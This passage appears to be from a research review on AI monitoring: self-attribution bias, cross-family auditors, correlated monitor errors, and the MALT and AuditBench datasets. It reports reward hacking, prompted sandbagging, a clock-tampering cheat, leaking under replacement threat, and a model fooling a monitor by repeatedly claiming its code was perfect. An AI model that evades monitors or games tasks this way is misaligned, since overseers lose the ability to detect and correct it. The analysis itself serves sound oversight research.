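Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied only where an action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared in the model's earlier message, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in one message. The last two versions imply that the model is the author without saying so.

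They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in four main settings:

- Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how correct they were. The projects' own tests supplied the right answer.
- Comments planted in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, led models to write insecure patches. The models then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
- Models rated actions in 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
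- Models handled company email under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents.

In the first setting, GPT-5 separated its correct patches from its incorrect ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. GPT-5 had recognized the same errors in the fresh conversation, so a lack of ability can't explain the drop. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. In the email setting, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. Letting models reason more didn't consistently help.

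The bias was largest on incorrect and harmful actions. GPT-5's ratings rose more for its incorrect patches than for its correct ones, which lowered the AUROC; a uniform rise would have left it unchanged. One reason may be that good patches already score near the top of the scale. Khullar and colleagues also suggest that producing an action works like a commitment that influences the later rating. This would distort ratings of bad actions more, because a fair assessment of a good action already agrees with the commitment. The experiments don't establish which explanation is right.

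### Why other models' transcripts give the wrong answer

The easiest way to test how well a model will monitor itself is to present saved transcripts from other models as its own work and see whether it catches the bad actions. This may overstate how accurately the model would judge work it actually wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way, while GPT-5, which had written them, scored only 0.89 to 0.92.

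That comparison changes which model does the rating as well as its relationship to the work being rated. However, when the researchers tested many pairs of models, the bias was concentrated in cases where a model rated its own work. A judge can therefore transfer well across other models' transcripts and still fail on its own. A threshold set on other models' transcripts would also be wrong for the judge's own, because it rates its own bad actions more favorably. The saved transcripts aren't always misleading, though, since ratings still shifted in the 200 computer-use scenarios, where the models hadn't produced the actions.

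Models' ratings of a patch changed little when they were told who wrote it. The ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the patch was labeled as the model's own, as another model's or as nobody's. In Chae and colleagues' study, all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled "your own selection" than to those labeled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range. Half a point out of ten is 5%, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

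Most models are also much worse at correcting errors in their own output than identical errors in a user's message, according to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). Adding the word "Wait" after the error restored much of the ability, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model review its own work in a new session. GPT-5's score of 0.99 in a fresh conversation suggests that this could remove most of the self-attribution bias without a second model.

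### Auditors from the same family and from others

A fresh conversation doesn't help if the model would make the same mistake again. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether another model could correct such mistakes. One model answered exam questions that came with a misleading cue, such as a claim that leading professors favored a wrong option. A second model, the auditor, saw the question, the cue and the first model's reasoning, then gave the final answer without any warning about the cue.

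The other cues were a false majority vote (bandwagon), an irrelevant paragraph (distraction) and the user's wrong opinion (sycophancy). The table shows accuracy on 200 questions per cue.

| First model | Auditor | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.835 | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.725 |
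| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-5 | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.905 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Kimi-K2.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.715 |

On the authority cue, accuracy rose from 0.665 without an audit to 0.740 with a same-family audit and 0.828 with GPT-4o as the auditor. GPT-4o also beat the same-family pair on bandwagon and distraction, but GLM-5 was far better than GPT-4o on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues conclude that same-family auditing isn't enough and that the best auditor depends on the bias.

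The evidence for the second conclusion is much stronger than for the first. The same-family audit checked the 7B model, while the others checked Qwen2.5-72B, which no Qwen model audited. The comparison therefore changed both the auditor and the model being audited. With 200 questions per figure, only the authority gap between GPT-4o and the same-family pair is larger than chance would easily produce, and barely so. On both authority and bandwagon, four of the five outside auditors did worse than the same-family pair.

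Differences between models don't explain the ranking either. The researchers measured how differently the models responded to five test prompts. Kimi-K2.5 was the least like the others, yet it was the worst auditor on authority and bandwagon. GPT-4o was about as close to the Qwen models as models in one family usually are to each other. Kimi resisted the authority cue well when it answered alone, scoring 0.820, but its accuracy fell to 0.500 after it read Qwen's reasoning. A model that resists a bad argument from a user may still accept it in another model's reasoning.

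Outside auditors had a clearer advantage in a second test, on sycophancy in choices between two replies. All five scored between 0.450 and 0.530, compared with 0.405 for the same-family pair and 0.255 for Qwen2.5-72B alone. But GPT-4o scored 0.585 when it judged alone, so replacing the original judge with GPT-4o would have worked better than auditing it.

### A control experiment with no family advantage

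Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found no benefit from a shared family. A natural-language autoencoder pairs a model that describes another model's activations in English with a model that reconstructs the activations from that description. Judges read either the description or the original conversation, then picked the true account of the conversation from a list with up to eight false ones.

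Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the accounts, but the Qwen judges showed no advantage over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in assessing them. When given the descriptions, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true account above a false one 60.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek. When given the conversations, they scored 98.8% and 99.9%, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B also gained no more from the descriptions than DeepSeek did.

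This control rules out one explanation for the study's results, but it is a weak test of family preference in general. The same model wrote both the true and the false accounts, so a preference for Qwen's prose would have applied equally to all of them. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, each choice was between texts from different families, so a preference for one family's prose could change the result.

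The other biases had little chance to appear either. The accounts were presented as outside material, so nothing in the conversation implied that the judge had written them. Denamganaï had also removed any false account that Qwen2.5-7B failed to reject, which took out many of the errors that a Qwen judge would be likely to miss. In *Chain-of-Models*, by contrast, the auditor saw the same cue that had already distorted the reasoning it was reading.

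### Does a judge from another family help?

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a common recommendation to reserve one model family for judging and test no models from it. This eliminates self-preference and self-attribution bias because the judge never assesses its own output. It also avoids preferences that a whole family shares, like those of the Claude judges that mislabeled another Claude model's refusals in the study by Lynch and colleagues.

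Judges from other families can have problems too. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places, whichever families were involved. An outside judge may also share training data with the model it assesses or make the same errors. It may also favor models that behave like itself, as *Great Models Think Alike* found.

An outside judge can also be worse because it is less capable. Suppose a strong judge passes a share s of bad work by unrelated models, and is k times as likely to pass bad work by its relatives. A weaker outside judge passes a share w of everyone's bad work. At equal false alarm rates, the outside judge catches more of the relatives' errors only if

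w < k × s

If s is 1% and k is 20, the strong judge passes 20% of its relatives' bad work. An unbiased outside judge that passes 30% would be a worse choice. If k is 1.8, the outside judge has to pass less than 1.8% to be the better choice. In the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio for its own code, but it was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

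When the aim is to rank models, a judge's miss rate matters less than whether that rate is similar for every model. A judge that misses 30% of every model's errors can still rank them fairly, but one that misses 1% of other families' errors and 20% of its own family's will favor its own family, even though it catches more errors in total.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Most of the improvement came from including accurate judges, and less from the variety of families.

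It is more reliable to test candidate judges on labeled errors from the model they will assess. Wang and colleagues did this with 25 questions per subject for each cue and picked the best auditor for each. On new questions, this raised average accuracy to 0.884, compared with 0.824 when they always used GPT-4o and 0.805 with no audit. When they ignored the labeled results and chose auditors only for being different from Qwen and resistant to the cues, they picked Kimi-K2.5 every time, and accuracy fell to 0.660.

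## When overseers make the same mistakes

Replacing a biased judge with one from another family helps little if the new judge misses the same errors. The same is true of monitors. Oversight monoculture is reliance on one model, family or method for most monitoring, so that one weakness affects all of it. The argument that this is dangerous has four steps:

1. Developers build most of their monitors from a few models.
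2. These models tend to make the same errors.
3. Adding another monitor of the same kind therefore catches little that the first one missed.
4. One weakness can therefore go unnoticed everywhere.

### Who supplies the monitors

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The post, from Apollo Research, proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer to test three claims about its monitoring: that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment (a model running inside the company but outside its control), and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. If the monitor and the agent are the same model, one flaw could cause both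 the misbehavior and the failure to report it, which would undermine the second and third claims.

Developers also use similar methods. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind both look for misuse, first with a probe that takes little compute and then with a language model. The two systems don't share every weakness, because Anthropic's probes read all of a model's layers and cover both the user's request and the reply, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and cover only the request. A harmless-looking request that produces a harmful reply could therefore get past Google DeepMind's probe and still trigger Anthropic's.

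A developer can also combine several detection methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers of internal monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. A probe and a reviewer use different evidence, so a persuasive explanation from the monitored agent might mislead the reviewer without affecting the probe.

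Using different oversight methods within one developer reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it. If the reviewer and the agent that investigates its alarms run on related models, a blind spot from their shared training could affect both. The people who check the results can correct a false alarm more easily than they can notice misbehavior that raised no alarm.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

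Software engineers studied this problem decades ago. To make critical systems more reliable, they had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the programs would fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. They ran each program on a million inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent.

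Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before: some inputs are harder than others. Applied to monitors, let θ(x) be the chance that a monitor built in a certain way misses case x. If two teams build monitors this way without any contact, the chance that both miss x is θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both miss) = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is a variance, which can't be negative, so two monitors built the same way can't do better than independence on average, and they match it only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise their errors coincide more often, even if the teams that built them didn't copy each other.

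Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to two different methods, A and B, each with its own hard cases:

P(both miss) = (mean θ_A)(mean θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative when the cases that are hard for overseer A tend to be easy for overseer B, and the pair then misses fewer cases than independence predicts.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases. Each misses 82% of a hard tenth of the cases and 2% of the rest. The table shows what happens when the hard tenth is the same for both monitors, when it is different, and when their misses are independent. The last two columns give the share of bad cases that the pair catches under two rules for raising an alarm.

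| Hard cases | Both miss | First monitor's misses that the second catches | Caught if either can raise an alarm | Caught if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1% | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| Same tenth | 6.8% | 32% | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Different tenths | 0.36% | 96% | 99.6% | 80.4% |

When the same cases are hard for two monitors, the second catches only about a third of what the first missed. Adding a third similar monitor lowers the miss rate from 6.8% to 5.5%. It would take twelve such monitors to get the rate below 1%, while two monitors with different hard cases reach 0.36%.

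The last column reverses the order because it covers systems where a language model reads only what a probe has flagged. A case gets through if either monitor misses it, so fewer cases get through when both miss the same ones. Such a cascade saves money and reduces false alarms, but it can't catch anything the probe missed. The third step of the argument therefore applies only where each monitor can raise an alarm by itself.

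A second monitor also has to do better than a simpler option, which is to lower the threshold on the first. The detector in the earlier bell-curve example caught 37% of bad cases at a 1% false positive rate, and it would catch 48% at a 2% rate. Adding an equally good detector with independent errors would catch 60%, with about the same number of false alarms as the lower threshold. But if the two detectors missed so many of the same cases that together they caught less than 48%, lowering the threshold would be better, unless they also tended to flag the same harmless transcripts and so raised fewer false alarms in total.

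### How similar models' errors are

The arithmetic leaves open how much real models' errors overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To find c_obs, imagine that each model answers a multiple-choice question by drawing an option at random according to its own probabilities. c_obs is the chance that two models draw the same option, averaged over all questions. c_exp is the same chance for two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

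c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right.

For example, if two models are always certain and are each right on 70% of four-option questions, their answers would match 52% of the time if they were unrelated. If they actually match 76% of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. For the two invented monitors, κ is 0.64 when their hard cases are the same and −0.07 when they are different.

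Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. They gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Better models could resemble the judge more and also deserve higher scores, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine.

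One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate when the same questions were multiple choice (51% against 41%). A judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even from another developer's model, so knowing the judge's family is not enough to predict its errors.

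The study also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
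| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The factors that made two models similar differed between the leaderboards. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5. Two strong models from different companies could therefore easily make more similar errors on Helm than two weaker ones from the same company.

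Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Some of the growing similarity may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same error. Suppose 3% of questions have a wrong key and models always give the true answer to them. Those questions would account for 10% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 70%, and 30% of those of a model that scores 90%. More accurate models would therefore seem to share more errors even if their real errors were unrelated.

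The measure used by Kim and colleagues also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they are wrong together. A monitor that answers yes or no can miss a bad case in only one way, so any two monitors that miss the same case give the same wrong answer. How often this happens matters, because two monitors that never miss the same case would be an excellent pair.

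### Forecasters and graders

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on probability estimates for 568 resolved forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

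But the figure overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no beliefs about the world. The correlation shows that consulting a second model adds little to these forecasts, which was Spiro's question, but not that the models have the same blind spots.

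*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a stronger test of whether different designs produce different errors. It compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. All five models graded essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers against the same criteria, and human ratings served as the correct labels.

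The language models and the decision models mostly made the same mistakes, even though only the language models reason before they answer. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated these errors.

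As a result, combining the two kinds of judge improved accuracy only slightly. When a decision model was unsure, the researchers passed the case to a language model. Even with the best threshold, chosen after seeing the labels, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It did save money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

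Some of this agreement could come from a shared grading standard that differs from the human raters' standard. Jev and the language models all graded more harshly than the human raters on most of the sets with graded scales. On essays by English learners, Jev matched the human rating 13.4% of the time and Luna 14.1%, compared with 51.4% for an individual human rater. This gap seems to reflect a different interpretation of the grades more than a failure to read the essays. The Decider matched the human rating 47.1% of the time, so the machines didn't all share that standard. The 96% figure covers only confident errors, which are the most likely to involve such a difference.

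None of these studies tested whether monitors miss the same misbehavior. The OwlSight experiment gives some reason to expect more variety in what they miss, because its two prompted monitors got very different scores for detecting sycophancy in the same model's reasoning. Even if their thresholds explain some of that gap, the monitors must have made many different errors.

A developer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on labeled misbehavior and counting the cases both miss. With 200 bad cases, the two hypothetical monitors would miss about 14 together if the same cases were hard for both, and about 2 if their errors were independent. So 200 cases are enough to distinguish a nearly useless second monitor from a useful one. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 1% from 0.36% would take well over a thousand.

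### Training that weakens several monitors at once

Two detectors with different weaknesses can also begin to fail together because the model they monitor changes. Developers may train a model on one detector's scores and use a second, held-out detector to check the result. This works only if the held-out detector stays accurate as the model learns to pass the first.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems where it could get full marks by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The model's reward was its task score minus a penalty based on one detector's suspicion score. The researchers then checked how the other detectors' scores had changed. They used these detectors:

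- a weak text monitor, Anthropic's Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.90 before training
- a strong text monitor, DeepSeek's chat model, with an AUROC of 0.99
- two probes, one of them trained on human-written examples of cheating on these problems.

Each text monitor had two versions, one given only the output and one also given the reasoning. The probes used activations from an unchanged copy of the original Qwen3-8B as it processed the trained model's text, so a probe could get worse only if what the trained model wrote had changed.

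Training against a probe made all the text monitors worse at separating cheats from honest code, and training against the weak text monitors made the probes worse at it too. Most detectors also got slightly worse when no detector was part of the reward, probably because the model's behavior had changed anyway. The researchers subtracted this decline and still found both effects.

In one run, the model trained against the weak monitor that read its reasoning and learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weak monitors completely. The strong monitor that read the reasoning still scored cheats high, but it began to score honest code high too, because the model praised that code in the same way. The strong monitor's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810, and both probes fell to chance.

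The strong text monitors were much harder to fool, and training against them seemed to improve most other detectors. In some runs, a held-out detector gave cheats lower scores but still ranked them above honest code, which resetting its threshold would fix. The experiment used only one starting model and one kind of task, and the error bars on many individual comparisons were wide. It still shows that a detector can get worse without being trained against, so a developer has to recheck held-out detectors after training.

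In the example with two monitors, suppose the model learns during training to cheat only in ways that are hard for the first monitor to catch, so that this monitor misses 82% of its cheats. If those cheats are also hard for the second monitor to catch, 67% get past both, up from 6.8% before training. If they are easy for the second monitor, only 1.6% get past both. Two monitors that rarely miss the same ordinary misbehavior may therefore share many more misses after training, because training can concentrate misbehavior in the cases that are hard for both.

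### How a weakness could go unnoticed everywhere

The general theory of the fourth step comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 analysis of algorithmic monoculture. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own evaluators, who are less accurate but make independent errors. They proved that using the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, and still leave both worse off than if they had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second takes the next candidate on the same ranking, without an independent evaluation that could correct the ranking's errors.

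This result doesn't apply directly to AI developers, because they don't compete for the same transcripts, though their incentive is similar. A developer benefits from picking the most accurate monitor available, but has little reason to consider whether the rest of the industry already relies on it.

Suppose agents at ten developers all learn the same new way to cheat, and each monitor has a 10% chance of being unable to detect it. On average, one developer in ten will miss the cheating, whether or not they share a monitor. But if they share one, there is a 10% chance that all ten miss it, compared with one in ten billion if they use ten monitors that fail independently. Even a shared monitor with half the chance of failing would leave a 5% risk that all ten miss it.

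Real monitors fall between these extremes, and the benefit of having different monitors depends on developers telling one another what they find. If nine monitors catch the new trick but their developers don't report it, the developer whose monitor missed it still won't know about it.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar for hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With the language models, about 20% got none. This shows that different models can be far from independent, though not all of the gap is shared error, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuitable.

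People can also discover misbehavior without monitors, through user complaints, broken software, or reading transcripts. OpenAI's October account includes red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors, and audits of internal traffic. These checks can reveal a shared blind spot if they don't start from the monitors' own alarms.

Random audits need a lot of reading, however. If one unflagged transcript in a thousand contains misbehavior, reviewers have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and they also have to recognize it. If they hand the reading to a language model, the audit may have the same weakness as the monitor it is supposed to check.

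### The case for a single strong monitor

There are still good reasons to put most of the effort into one monitor, most obviously accuracy. A monitor that misses 5% of bad cases catches more than two monitors that each miss 10% and tend to miss the same ones, because together those two still miss 6.8%. A single monitor also produces only one set of false alarms. Pombal and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more than variety in the panels of judges they tested. In the training experiment, the strong text monitor also held up best.

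Each additional monitor also adds validation work. Each threshold needs its own set of harmless cases, and thresholds often don't carry over to a new agent, so three monitors watching five agents could need 15 thresholds, each checked against labeled misbehavior. A team might learn more by spending that effort on finding one monitor's weaknesses.

A single monitor also makes responsibility clearer, because one team can own it, publish its miss rate and answer for its failures. With several overlapping monitors, each team may assume that another system will catch what its own misses. A single monitor would also give outside evaluators a more clearly defined system to test when they check Apollo's second claim, that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment.

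These arguments mostly favor one excellent monitor over several mediocre ones. They are weaker against adding a second monitor whose hard cases are different. In the example above, the single monitor misses 5%, while the pair with different hard cases misses 0.36%. Such a pair is hard to find, and coming from different developers is poor evidence that two monitors have different hard cases. Counting how often both monitors miss the same example of labeled misbehavior is a better test, provided the examples come from more than one model.

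The second monitor doesn't have to be a language model. A comparison of the test files before and after a run, or a log that the agent can't edit, can expose tampering however convincing the agent's explanation is. Such checks are narrow and would make poor monitors by themselves, but they don't depend on a language model's judgment, so they are less likely to fail on the same cases as a language model.

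## Training and test cases drawn from too few models

A developer who counts the cases that two monitors both miss learns only about the kinds of misbehavior in the test set. If nearly all the test cases come from one model, the count may poorly predict how often both monitors will miss misbehavior by the next model.

Red-team diversity is the variety among the examples of misbehavior that people use to train or test a detector. It has at least four axes:

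- The models that misbehaved. For example, the Kelp detector did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B when its training replies came from another model.
- The cause. Natural misbehavior arises without any push from the researchers, prompted misbehavior follows an instruction, and fine-tuned misbehavior comes from training designed to produce it.
- The tasks the models were working on.
- The people or models that searched for failures. Someone who searches transcripts for the word "hack" will find models that write openly about hacking and miss models that cheat silently.

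A large number of transcripts doesn't guarantee variety on any of these axes. Ten thousand runs of one model under one instruction still cover only one model and one cause.

### What MALT contains

METR released MALT, a collection of labeled agent transcripts, in October 2025 because it had no reliable examples for checking its monitors. MALT has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, covering 403 software and research tasks.

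Most of the transcripts are harmless. Only 1,676 show behavior that reviewers labeled a possible problem, and 1,505 of those come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet following instructions to misbehave. There are 103 natural examples of reward hacking.

| Axis | Reward hacking | Prompted sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, with almost half the runs from OpenAI's o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet only |
| Cause | Natural | Instructions in the system prompt |
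| Tasks | Software and research | Software and research |
| Search | Unusual scores, keywords and automatic classification, then human review | Researchers listed likely behaviors and wrote instructions for them |

METR used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic's interface exposed the model's raw reasoning and the model followed the instructions far more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen models did. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found no severe cases. A dataset built this way favors models that misbehave on request and reveal their reasoning, which may be the easiest ones to monitor.

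The sandbagging transcripts also needed editing because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote those passages to make sabotage look like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own aim. All the reasoning in the dataset went through the same editing step, so that the editing wouldn't reveal which runs were sandbagging.

The published breakdown by model covers 98 of the 103 reward-hacking runs. Some of these runs got around a constraint, for example by submitting a copy of the original model instead of training a new one. Others only ignored an instruction, such as a ban on handwritten training examples.

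| Model | Reward-hacking runs | Runs that only ignored an instruction | Harmless runs that a person checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 14 | 504 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 10 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 11 | 0 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| All others | 9 | 1 | 1 |

One way to summarize such a table is the effective number of models:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

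Each p is one model's share of the runs. If ten models contributed equally, N would be 10. N is about 3.9 for these reward-hacking runs and 1 for the prompted sandbagging runs.

The model and the kind of cheating are also hard to separate. Nearly all the runs that only ignored an instruction come from two Claude models, so if a monitor did badly on those runs, either the model or the behavior could be the reason. The counts depend on which runs the reviewers chose to examine, so they don't show that o3 cheats more than Claude does.

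### What the monitor scores show

METR tested ordinary language models as monitors, with one prompt for each kind of misbehavior. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, about as many false alarms as METR's staff could review, they caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

The sandbagging result is good evidence that a monitor can recognize when Claude 3.7 Sonnet is underperforming because it was told to. It is much weaker evidence about a model that sandbags unprompted or reveals less in its reasoning. The monitors did noticeably worse on sandbagging when the researchers hid the reasoning, probably because some of the sandbagging left no trace in the output. The researchers also rewrote the reasoning in four styles, including vaguer wording and a mix of languages, and the monitors did about as well as they had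 with the original. The rewriting varied the style, but the plans for sandbagging still came from one model.

The harmless runs used to measure the false positive rate also came from few models. Of the 1,014 in the test, 988 came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Only one came from o3, which supplied the most cheating runs, so the test can't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag o3's harmless runs.

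This imbalance is a bigger problem for anyone who trains a detector on these runs. A rule that flagged every run except those by Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would catch 71 of the 98 reward-hacking runs and flag only 26 of the 1,014 harmless ones. Its AUROC would be 0.85, although it uses only the model's identity and no evidence of cheating. A rule that flagged every run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet would perfectly separate the prompted sandbagging from the checked harmless runs.

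The monitors in the test weren't trained on MALT, so they couldn't have learned these shortcuts, but a probe or monitor trained on it could. MALT also contains 1,801 unchecked runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that are probably harmless. Adding them would remove the sandbagging shortcut but would also add some wrong labels, which METR estimates at 6% of the unchecked runs.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in one test of their probe. The cheating runs came from copies of Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to cheat, and the honest runs came from the original model and from copies penalized for cheating. The probe's score may therefore partly reflect other differences between these models.

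A monitor can also look better than it is when people use it to find the test cases. In one run, an agent altered the clock that timed its code to make the code seem a thousand times faster, and o4-mini gave the run a cheating score of 0 out of 10. If people had used only o4-mini to find examples of cheating, the test would have left out this run, and o4-mini's catch rate would have looked higher.

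### What a second model adds

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) measures how much a detector gains from training on more than one model. Their detector predicts whether an agent will succeed at its task, so the evidence about misbehavior is indirect.

A fixed text encoder converts each of the agent's actions, and each response from its environment, into a list of numbers. A small trained network then turns the whole run into a single point. For each new task, the detector needs a few labeled runs, normally four successes and four failures. It averages the points in each group and compares a new run's distance to the two averages:

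P(success) = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

Here d₁ is the distance to the average success and d₂ is the distance to the average failure. If d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 2, the predicted chance of success is 73%.

The table shows AUROC on new tasks, averaged over three benchmarks. The first column of scores gives a separate result for each of the other two models.

| Tested on | Trained on one other model | Trained on both other models | Trained on the same model |
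|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.768, 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.814, 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.763, 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.861 |

Adding a second model to the training set raised the average score on an unseen model from 0.795 to 0.835. Training that included the target model gave about 0.86, so the second model closed roughly three-fifths of the gap. Similarly, when Alpman and Altun averaged probes across families, most of the benefit came from the second family.

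Gill and colleagues attribute the gain to variety among models, because all three models worked on the same set of tasks. But adding a second model also added runs, and perhaps tasks. For each model, the researchers left out tasks it almost always passed or almost always failed, which left 36 training tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on one benchmark. Adding DeepSeek's runs to GPT-5-mini's would therefore have added new tasks.

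Training on several models didn't help detectors with unfamiliar kinds of task. The three benchmarks covered customer service, calls to software functions, and medical diagnosis. A detector trained on all three models scored between 0.617 and 0.816 on a benchmark missing from its training, compared with 0.793 to 0.923 for detectors trained on that benchmark alone. The same network with random weights scored higher than the trained one on every unfamiliar benchmark. Detectors trained on all three benchmarks scored at most 0.015 below those trained on a single benchmark.

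### How researchers plant the behavior

When natural examples of misbehavior are scarce, researchers can train it into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that the training method can change which detection tools look best.

Researchers planted 14 hidden behaviors in Llama-3.3-70B, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned a behavior from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalizes confessions. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

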